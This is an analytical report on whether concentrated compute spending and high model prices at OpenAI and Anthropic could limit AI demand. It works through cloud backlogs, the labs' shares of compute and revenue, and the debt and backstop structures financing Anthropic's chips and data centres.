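# Concentrated compute spending and high prices at a few AI labs as a possible limit on AI demand

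## The claim and the terms it uses

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They need very large amounts of compute, the industry's term for specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs this report mainly concerns, have promised to buy compute for years ahead and plan to pay for it largely by selling the use of their models. Those models cost much more to use than rival models that anyone can download.

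Some people think high prices at a few AI labs will drive customers to cheaper models, leaving the labs with too little revenue to honour their compute contracts. Cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders would then have invested in capacity that the labs could not pay for. The industry would have hit a demand bottleneck, meaning that growth is limited by what customers will pay for, even though companies could build and finance more.

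### How the money moves

*Open vs. closed models*, by the asset manager Vontobel, describes the industry as five layers. Users pay application makers, which pay labs for the use of their models. The labs rent compute from cloud companies, which buy chips from chipmakers. Some companies operate in more than one layer. OpenAI sells its own application, ChatGPT, and Google makes chips, runs a cloud and trains models.

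The clouds are either hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, had large businesses long before the AI boom. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Both pay builders and power companies as well as chipmakers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School calculates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment and the rest on the building and its power supply.

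Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will fund more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' additional compute between 2025 and 2028. Lenders want a tenant with good credit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating. The labs therefore rent capacity from hyperscalers, which do have one, and in effect use the hyperscalers' credit. Neoclouds have weaker credit, and lenders often lend to them on the strength of their customer contracts, The Information reported. A compute contract can therefore help secure a loan to fund a building well before any user has paid for the model's output.

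Some money also flows the other way. Chipmakers and hyperscalers buy stakes in labs and neoclouds, which in turn commit to buying chips or computing power for years. The Bank for International Settlements calls this circular financing in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. In *The AI Demand Bubble* (2026), the technology writer Ed Zitron cites investments in Anthropic of $10 billion from Google and $5 billion from Amazon, made within about a week of each other. He expects the money to return to the same two companies as payment for compute. To the extent he is right, a cloud's sales to a lab are weaker evidence of what end customers want than its sales to a bank or a supermarket.

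### What the customer pays for

Training a model is a large expense that comes before the first sale. Inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, costs money each time someone uses the model. Vontobel's analysts cite a Deloitte forecast that inference will account for about two thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from one third in 2023, so demand for chips increasingly depends on how much people use the models.

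Labs measure and bill for model use in tokens, chunks of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. They charge several times more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. Agents, programs that chain together many model calls to finish a task, use far more tokens than conversations do.

A closed model is one that customers can use only through its developer or the developer's licensed partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The seller of a closed model has to recover the cost of training from the price of tokens. Any cloud company can download an open-weight model and compete with others to sell inference on it. The model's developer usually hopes to earn money some other way.

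For example, suppose a company's software reads 400 million tokens in a month and writes 50 million. At the June 2026 prices listed in Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance*, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the company would pay $4,000 plus $2,500, or $6,500. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30, would cost it $3,500. V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 14 and 28 cents, would cost it $70.

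The comparison somewhat overstates the cheap model's advantage. It assumes that all three models need the same number of tokens and do the job equally well, but buyers care about cost per task, meaning the total cost of finishing a piece of work. The prices have also changed. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported in September that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna halved the cost for top business customers, and that Anthropic said Opus 5.5 costs around 40% less to run than Opus 5.

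### Commitments and backlog

A compute commitment is a lab's contractual promise to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. The supplier reports the same promise as backlog, or "remaining performance obligations" in accounting terms. Advisor Perspectives (2026) defines this as the total value of signed contracts for cloud computing that the supplier has not yet delivered. The computing may be undelivered because the supplier lacks the capacity or because the customer doesn't need it yet, and the total doesn't separate the two.

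On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

It is harder to say how firm such promises are. A former seller of Microsoft's cloud services, who signs as MZ and owns Microsoft shares, describes how big cloud contracts usually work (MZ, 2026). The customer commits to a total over several years, the supplier invoices for actual use, and most of the use falls late in the term. If the customer falls short, the supplier may bill for the difference at the end, but in practice the two sides tend to fold the shortfall into their next deal. MZ therefore thinks renegotiation is more likely than default. MZ's experience is with ordinary corporate customers, though, and the labs' contracts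 may well be stricter. The BIS economists complain that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly.

The labs' customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, wrote that Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers, while its customers can leave whenever they like.

### Five links

With these terms the claim can be set out as a chain:

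1. A few labs account for much of the demand for new compute.
2. Suppliers and lenders have built, and borrowed, on the strength of those labs' promises.
3. The labs need high revenue to keep the promises.
4. The labs' prices push customers to cheaper models.
5. Growth elsewhere does not make up for the revenue the labs lose.

The claim fails if any link fails. If the clouds could fill their new data centres with other customers, a lab in trouble would be one bad account among thousands of customers. If investors were willing to cover a lab's losses for another five years, its revenue in 2027 would hardly matter to its suppliers. The chain is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each link had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have only about a 33% chance. The links aren't really independent, because a lab with heavy commitments has more reason to keep its prices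 high, which ties the third link to the fourth. The chance would therefore probably be somewhat higher than 33%, but still well below 80%.

The first link has some support. According to Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of cloud companies' backlog of about $2 trillion. But backlog is promised future spending, and a lab's share of it can be much larger than its share of this year's cloud sales.

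The fourth link can reduce a lab's revenue without many customers leaving. The industry analyst Nick Patience writes that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price" (Patience 2026, *Patience on AI*). A buyer who can credibly threaten to switch may get a discount and stay. The lab then keeps the account but loses part of the revenue, a loss that market share alone would not show.

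The word "elsewhere" is crucial in the fifth link because who benefits from growth in AI use depends on where it happens. Lower prices might lead a lab's own customers to use so much more that they pay it more in total, which would rescue the labs. Economists call the general pattern the Jevons paradox, after the observation that Britain burned more coal once engines used it more efficiently. The growth might instead come from people running open-weight models, which also need chips. Chipmakers would then be fine, and most clouds might be too, but a lender whose loan depends on Anthropic's or OpenAI's payments would have no claim on the new revenue.

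Even if one step in the chain doesn't hold, the building boom could end badly for another reason, such as higher interest rates, which worry the BIS economists.

### Three things "weak demand" can mean

People who argue about AI demand are often measuring different things. Weak demand can mean that customers use fewer tokens, that they pay the labs less money, or that the world needs less compute. Any one of these can easily happen without the others.

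In a hypothetical market with a single lab, customers use only the lab's closed model in the first month. A year later, the lab has cut its price and some of the work has moved to open-weight models, whose low price has also brought in a lot of work that nobody would have paid for before. The closed model needs one unit of compute per billion tokens, and the open-weight models need a quarter of that.

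| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the closed model | 100 billion | 80 billion |
| Closed price per million tokens | $10 | $8 |
| Tokens on open-weight models | none | 400 billion |
| Open-weight price per million tokens | n/a | $1 |
| Paid to the lab | $1,000,000 | $640,000 |
| Paid to hosts of open-weight models | $0 | $400,000 |
| Compute needed | 100 units | 180 units |

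Token use has nearly quintupled and the need for compute has risen by 80%, but the lab's revenue has fallen by 36%. Total spending has risen by 4% at the prices chosen, but would have fallen by 16% if the open-weight models cost 50 cents per million tokens.

Suppose that in the first month the lab had signed a long contract for 100 units of compute at $7,000 each. The $700,000 total looked safe when the lab's revenue was $1 million. A year later, its revenue is below $700,000, even though demand is booming by two of the three measures. The hosts of open-weight models can't take over the contract on the same terms, because they earn only $4,000 for each unit of compute they use. The lab's supplier may therefore not be paid in full, and this risk would not show up in a chart of token use.

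Real markets show parts of this pattern. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many models, open-weight models process most of the tokens but account for a small minority of the spending, according to data cited by Vontobel's analysts. Strategists at the trading firm Citadel Securities describe the same split in *Elastic Expectations*. They write that cheaper AI can raise overall consumption while capable open-weight models limit what closed labs can charge, and they regard this tension as unresolved. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that labs can sell enormous volumes of tokens and still see their margins shrink. The claim about a demand bottleneck is mainly about money paid to labs, so figures for token use can't settle it alone.

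### Who believes it

Zitron makes the strongest version of the claim. He thinks that the big clouds' growth depends mostly on two unprofitable labs, and that most of the hyperscalers' spending on data centres exists to serve them. The word "unprofitable" now needs qualifying, because Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

Some corporate buyers also make the claim. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the household-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that concern over cost was the fairest criticism of AI so far. The concern had eased by September, when business customers at a conference said that open models and cheaper releases from the labs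 were holding down their costs while they got as much or more out of AI, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. This is good for chip sellers, but whether it is good for the labs depends on how much more AI these customers use.

Lenders have also grown nervous. In *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) described sharpening "fear and exasperation" among them in October. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The lenders' worry overlaps only partly with Zitron's. Parekh describes a fear that the revenue to repay the loans will arrive later than the borrowers assumed, which could happen even if no customer used an open-weight model.

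In the spring of 2026, several labs had the opposite worry, that they had bought too little compute, according to conversations Albergotti (2026) had with them for *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. The labs have an interest in saying so, and the conversations took place months before the autumn's price cuts. Among cloud analysts, Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, dismisses the worry about concentrated spending outright and points to the hyperscalers' broad range of customers. MZ takes a middle position, seeing a risk at Microsoft that is real but smaller than critics say, and a larger one at Google.

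Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that capital, power and specialised infrastructure were the main limits on AI's growth. Vontobel's analysts also start from scarcity, arguing that as long as compute is short, its owners can charge high prices for it however cheap the models become. They think cheap open-weight models would threaten the hyperscalers only once compute was abundant, or once customers stopped using more when prices fell.

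## How much of AI compute spending comes from a few labs

If OpenAI or Anthropic ran short of money, the damage to its suppliers would depend on how much of their business came from that lab. Estimates of this share range from about a sixth to nearly nine tenths, depending on what is counted.

| What one counts | Labs' share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute in use, end of 2025 | 15–20% (both labs) | Estimate |
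| Microsoft's cloud revenue, July to September 2026 | 16% (OpenAI alone) | Calculated from disclosures |
| Google Cloud's revenue, 2026 | 27% (both labs) | Estimate |
| Cloud companies' backlog, May 2026 | About half of $2 trillion (both labs) | Partly disclosed, partly estimated |
| AI start-ups' revenue, May 2026 | 89% (both labs) | Press reports |

The shares differ mainly because they cover different periods and different buyers. Compute in use is what the labs had at one moment, while backlog can include ten years of future spending. The compute that Google and Meta use themselves counts towards the world total but not as cloud revenue.

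### Compute in use

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most careful estimate of who uses the world's AI chips. It puts OpenAI at 10–15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20%. The total is probably still under half after adding xAI, now part of SpaceX, and the labs inside Google and Meta.

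Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. OpenAI disclosed that this capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts it into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as two and a half H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100s. A mix of roughly three older chips to two newer ones averages about 945 H100 equivalents per megawatt, or 1.8 million for 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch's full model, which also includes some still older chips, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

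OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing that by plausible rental prices gives 1.64 million H100s, nearly the same as the first method's result.

The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or that the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper. For Google and Meta, the hard part is separating the labs' compute use from that of the rest of the company.

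Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in September. The medians, in H100 equivalents, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for xAI. They add up to about 6.1 million.

The five labs' share of the world's running AI chips depends on how quickly buyers install them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. Epoch AI leans towards the shorter delay. CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025, although the delay after a sale may be longer because a chipmaker may book the sale before the cloud company receives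 the chip. "Under half" is therefore a reasonable but uncertain estimate for the five labs together. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, the medians come to 18% or 24%, depending on the delay.

These shares leave out some of the compute that runs the labs' models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Epoch thinks that counting such services might add as much as five percentage points.

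Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. The companies with the most money invested in chips are therefore mostly different from the ones whose customers have to pay for them.

### Will two labs take most of it?

All of those estimates describe the end of 2025, and the two labs have grown quickly since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's own accounts support the quarterly figure. Its compute costs were 58% of its revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops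 a $63bn chip deal*), and that revenue was $17 billion (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*), which implies compute costs of $9.9 billion.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic is spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, which brings the total to about $90 billion. That is about 9% of worldwide capital expenditure on AI, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. This percentage understates the labs' size because a cloud company pays for a data centre up front and then collects rent for years. The labs' share of new capacity is a better measure and is much higher.

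The chip analyst Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a few labs account for about a third of AI compute spending in 2026. In an August interview (*Dylan Patel*, 2026), he forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have most of the world's compute by 2028. He expects this because they earn more from each unit of compute than other buyers do. A megawatt of compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, he says, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Earning that much lets a company outbid almost anyone for the next data centre.

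The $50 million is a high point and seems to refer to compute that serves customers. Anthropic also uses a great deal of compute for research, which earns nothing directly. Its third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times the cost of all the compute it rents. At Patel's prices, that is $17 million to $26 million of revenue per megawatt, which still exceeds the cost of the compute but leaves much less room to outbid others.

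Epoch's May analysis gives a similar result over a longer period. If two labs with 20% of the world's compute quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

The labs' projected share of compute depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the world's 16 million H100 equivalents triple every year, and each lab's compute grows as fast as its spending has, threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. The two labs would then have about 29% of the total at the end of 2028. If each dollar also bought 30% more compute every year, they would have 63%. Chips have historically become more cost-effective at about that pace, according to Epoch AI, but the price of renting them rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Patel's forecast is therefore possible, but the labs'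 spending growth alone isn't enough to reach it.

World supply may also grow more slowly than in that example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Slower growth would raise the labs' share if they kept buying at the same pace, though they would have to take more of the new capacity from other buyers. Once they had most of the new capacity, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry built more. Epoch calculates that quadrupling the labs' compute every year after that would require capital spending to more than double each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

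Patel's argument is also in tension with the claim about a demand bottleneck, because he expects the labs to take most of the compute on the strength of their high revenue. If customers leave for cheaper models, the labs lose the advantage that lets them outbid everyone, and their share may never reach half. Their suppliers would then depend on them less for future business, but the contracts already signed would remain.

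### What the clouds earn from the labs today

Only Microsoft publishes how much it earns from one of these labs. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, and accounting rules require it to disclose business with a company this closely related. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which MZ calculates was 11.2% of Microsoft's cloud revenue.

The share has risen since. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). Microsoft's cloud revenue for the same quarter was $63.9 billion (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1* earnings release), so OpenAI's share of that was about 16%. But cloud revenue here includes online office software, which has little to do with renting out chips. Azure, which does rent out chips, had revenue of $33.2 billion (dasTECHNO, *Microsoft Quartalszahlen*,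 2026), and OpenAI's share of that could be as high as 30%. It is probably lower, because the $10 billion includes Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales as well as payments for computing.

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI looks far greater when measured against its AI business alone. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of the company's filings in August that put the share at around 70%. That looks about right, since Microsoft's AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion in the spring (Neowin, *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*), and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of that. Microsoft had therefore sold rather little AI to anyone else, which matters for the claim about demand, though the figure does not show that Microsoft as a whole depends on OpenAI.

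People who think cloud providers depend on the labs often cite the labs' share of revenue growth rather than their share of total revenue. One widely quoted figure attributes 69% of the growth in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which included Azure, to OpenAI. MZ found that this figure comes from dividing the $17.2 billion OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft in 2025 by the $24.8 billion increase in the segment's revenue that year.

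The critics' calculation wrongly treats all of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft as new. MZ estimates that OpenAI had already spent $6–13 billion with Microsoft in 2024, so its payments rose by only $4–11 billion, or 17–45% of the segment's growth. The same mistake understates growth in the rest of the segment, which critics put at 8% and MZ puts at 15–25%.

MZ attributes between 20% and 46% of Microsoft's cloud growth in the year to June 2026 to OpenAI. About half the width of that range depends on whether growth is measured for Microsoft's whole cloud business or for the narrower segment. The rest comes from not knowing what OpenAI paid the year before, which Microsoft did not have to disclose. For the whole cloud business, the range is 20–31%.

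Results for the September quarter, which came after MZ's analysis, suggest that the figure has risen. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by about $14.7 billion from a year earlier. OpenAI's payments rose during the year to June and averaged $6 billion a quarter, so they were probably below $6 billion in the first quarter of that year. If so, their rise to $10 billion in the latest September quarter accounted for more than $4 billion, or at least 27%, of Microsoft's cloud growth. If the payments grew by the same percentage each quarter, they started at about $4.2 billion and OpenAI supplied nearly 40% of the growth.

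MZ thinks Microsoft would be fine if OpenAI disappeared, and the newer figures partly support this. Without OpenAI's $10 billion, Microsoft's cloud revenue would have been $53.9 billion, still more than the roughly $49 billion it earned a year earlier with OpenAI's money included. But it would have grown about 10% instead of 30%. Microsoft could easily survive that, though investors who had bought shares expecting 30% growth would be unhappy, and the company would have much less reason to keep building at the current rate.

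The labs probably matter more at Google. MZ cites an estimate by the bank UBS that they provide 27% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026, and infers that they supplied 40–53% of its growth over the previous year. Google doesn't disclose anything that would confirm either number. Amazon doesn't publish what the labs pay it either, and MZ considers the estimates for Amazon the least certain of the three.

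### What the labs have promised to spend

In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*. That share is worth about $281 billion. The total backlog was $392 billion a quarter earlier, before Microsoft booked OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

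The wider figure for the two labs, more than half of about $2 trillion, is less well supported. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Adding OpenAI's $281 billion at Microsoft gives $533 billion, a little over a quarter of the total. To reach half, OpenAI's contracts with its other suppliers, such as Oracle and Amazon, would have to total roughly $470 billion. This is plausible, since Oracle is one of OpenAI's main suppliers, but it means "more than half" is an estimate based only partly on disclosed figures.

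The same commitments allow a rough breakdown by supplier. The backlogs in the table are disclosed, and the labs' shares are estimates.

| Supplier | Backlog | The two labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion, September 2026 | OpenAI about 42%, Anthropic about 5% |
| Google Cloud | $514 billion, June 2026 | Anthropic about 22%, plus OpenAI's contract |
| Amazon | $496 billion, June 2026 | Anthropic about 22%, plus OpenAI's contract |

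The 42% figure assumes that OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft is still $281 billion, as it was in January. OpenAI has since used some of that and may have committed to more. Anthropic's shares of the backlog may be slightly too high, because the draft prospectus surfaced in October and could include deals signed after June. Cloud companies' backlog also leaves out some of Anthropic's spending commitments. The draft listed more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips from the chipmaker Broadcom, which would not appear as a customer order in a cloud company's books.

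As in other big cloud contracts, most of the labs' spending seems to come late. The average remaining life of Amazon's cloud contracts, weighted by value, stayed at about four years for two years and then rose to 6.4 by June 2026, while the backlog grew from $195 billion to $496 billion in twelve months. MZ calculates that the contracts Amazon added must have an average life of nearly eight years. A ten-year contract with equal payments has an average life of five years. For that average to reach eight, payments would have to grow by about 61% a year, and the customer would pay only about half a percent of the total in the first year. MZ warns against treating the 61% as a forecast, because Amazon doesn't disclose how long the new contracts run, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that most of the spending comes late.

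A hypothetical cloud company shows how this affects the different measures. A lab signs a six-year, $63 billion contract with the company, paying $1 billion in the first year and doubling its payment each year. The company's other customers have also signed contracts totaling $63 billion, so the lab accounts for half of the backlog. The others spend $31 billion in the first year, some of it under those contracts and some without a contract, and their spending grows by 10% a year.

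| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays | $1 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $32 billion |
| Others pay | $31.0 billion | $34.1 billion | $37.5 billion | $49.9 billion |
| Lab's share of revenue | 3% | 6% | 10% | 39% |
| Lab's share of the year's growth | n/a | 24% | 37% | 78% |

In the first year, the lab would account for so much of the company's backlog that the company would seem dangerously dependent on it, even though the lab would contribute very little of its revenue. If the lab failed in the second year, the company would lose 6% of its revenue. But it would already be constructing buildings for the sixth year, when it expected the lab to pay $32 billion.

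This is also why ranking the clouds by backlog can mislead. MZ argues that labs make up a larger share of Amazon's backlog than of any other cloud's, but that Amazon has earned little from it so far, while Google already depends on labs for a large part of its revenue. Google expects to recognise just over half of its backlog as revenue within 24 months. MZ puts that at about $130 billion a year, more than the $99 billion a year Google Cloud was earning from all its customers in mid-2026. Trouble at a lab would therefore probably reduce Google's sales long before Amazon's.

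### The labs' share of AI revenue

Press reports in May 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at 89% of all revenue earned by AI start-ups. The two labs' combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn*) and Anthropic's was $17 billion, for a total of $27 billion.

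The 89% counts only start-ups' revenue. It leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn from AI, as well as the advertising that Meta sells with the help of AI recommendations. Nobody has a good figure for the total, partly because companies such as Meta don't charge separately for their AI. The two labs' share of all this AI revenue is certainly lower than 89%, perhaps much lower.

Chinese companies, which publish many of the leading open-weight models, hardly reduce the concentration of spending in a few labs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Chinese models hosted on American clouds can still take business from those labs.

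The labs' dominance among companies that sell AI is in some ways more worrying for AI demand than their share of compute. Much of the money that customers pay specifically for AI reaches the industry through these two companies. If that money stopped coming in, no third start-up of similar size could take over their contracts.

### Who else buys compute

The buyers who could take over are mostly much larger companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. Google says it devotes roughly half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. The rest goes to Google DeepMind and to products such as recommendations. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram,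 and it has since moved more of them to its lab. Since late 2025 Meta has signed large contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Google and Meta fund most of their AI compute spending from advertising, so their demand for compute doesn't depend on OpenAI's token prices. Cheaper models might save them money. Their demand is the best reason to doubt that trouble at two labs would leave the world's data centres idle.

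The remaining users are harder to count. Epoch lists smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and people working on image generation, biology and robotics, but does not break down their use. Ordinary businesses also buy a lot of cloud computing unrelated to AI. This adds to cloud providers' revenue, but much of it doesn't run on AI chips, so these customers could not simply switch to using a data centre built for Anthropic.

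So far, compute has moved from other users to the labs. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal suggests that capacity can change hands quickly while it is scarce. Nobody yet knows how quickly xAI could find another tenant if Anthropic gave the capacity up, or at what price.

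Particular suppliers can also depend more on one lab than worldwide averages suggest. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of the company's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. Epoch's figures also imply that Anthropic used around 58% of all Trainium2 capacity. Amazon would have struggled to find another customer for that many Trainium chips, even though Anthropic may have had less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the time.

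## How the labs' promises pay for data centres

Amazon can afford to build a campus for a single customer, even if it would struggle to find another. Many of the companies building data centres for the labs are far less wealthy, so they borrow against the rent a lab has promised to pay.

### From a lease to a loan

A lab, or a company working for it, first agrees to lease specific chips or a specific building for several years. The organisers of the deal then set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own those chips or that building and collect the rent. The SPV borrows most of the cost from banks, insurers and private-credit funds (which lend investors' money directly to companies) and uses the rent to repay the loans.

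If the lab stops paying rent, the lenders can claim the chips or the building, which serve as collateral. A lender who doubts that the lab will still be paying in year four may want more protection, so many deals add a backstop, which is a richer company's promise to cover part of the lenders' loss. That company is usually a supplier that profits from the project, and it pays nothing unless the lenders lose money.

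Because the SPV owns nothing else, lenders only have to assess one lease and one set of assets, and the supplier can work out the most it could lose. But if the lease fails, the SPV has no other business that could repay the lenders.

### Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines the financing of Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, most of it for chips.

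A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from lenders led by funds that Apollo manages. The loan is to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, which Anthropic leases for five years. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, and expect to have paid around $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic got into trouble before then, the lenders would have lent only against chips that already existed.

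The debt has three parts, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than B lenders. Broadcom's promise can explain only part of that gap, because A2 lenders also get their money back before B lenders do, which would be worth something even without the promise.

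To see how the two protections work, suppose that the SPV has borrowed the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it when Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom can either take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If it arranges a sale, the proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom then covers what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Ignoring interest and legal costs, the losses would be:

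| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 billion | $3.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

At a sale price of $31 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders recover everything without Broadcom's help, while the B lenders lose most of their money. A2 lenders would therefore have accepted less than 8.5% even without a backstop. If they had asked for 7%, for example, the backstop would account for 1.25 points of the 2.75-point gap, and being repaid before the B lenders would account for the other 1.5. Nobody knows the real split, because the SPV sold no A2 debt without the backstop. Epoch therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on what the backstop saves. On $24 billion that is $660 million a year, and the true saving is probably well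 below that.

Even this bound is a little loose, because the 8.5% may already reflect some of Broadcom's support. If Broadcom took over the lease, the rent would continue and B lenders might benefit too.

The backstop also depends on Broadcom's own finances. Anthropic is most likely to stop paying when demand for AI is weak, which is also when used TPUs would sell for the least and Broadcom would be selling fewer new ones. Mizuho analysts estimate that Broadcom will earn $21 billion from Anthropic this year, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Broadcom could therefore lose a very large customer and have to pay on its guarantee at about the same time. Campbell and Pau report in The Information that Nvidia has also helped finance its customers' purchases, but they consider Broadcom's deal riskier because Broadcom has less money.

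### The buildings

A separate set of loans pays for the data centres that will house Anthropic's TPUs. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Each will lease its building to Fluidstack, a company that supplies data-centre capacity, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has promised the lenders some protection in case Fluidstack stops paying.

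The loans for the buildings come to about $10.6 million per megawatt. The chip loan is as much as three times that, so most of the borrowed money is for chips, which lose value much sooner than buildings do.

At one of the five sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one is delivered, under a ten-year lease that can run for another ten. Google's backstop for each building also begins only when that building's lease does. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for the backstop, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares.

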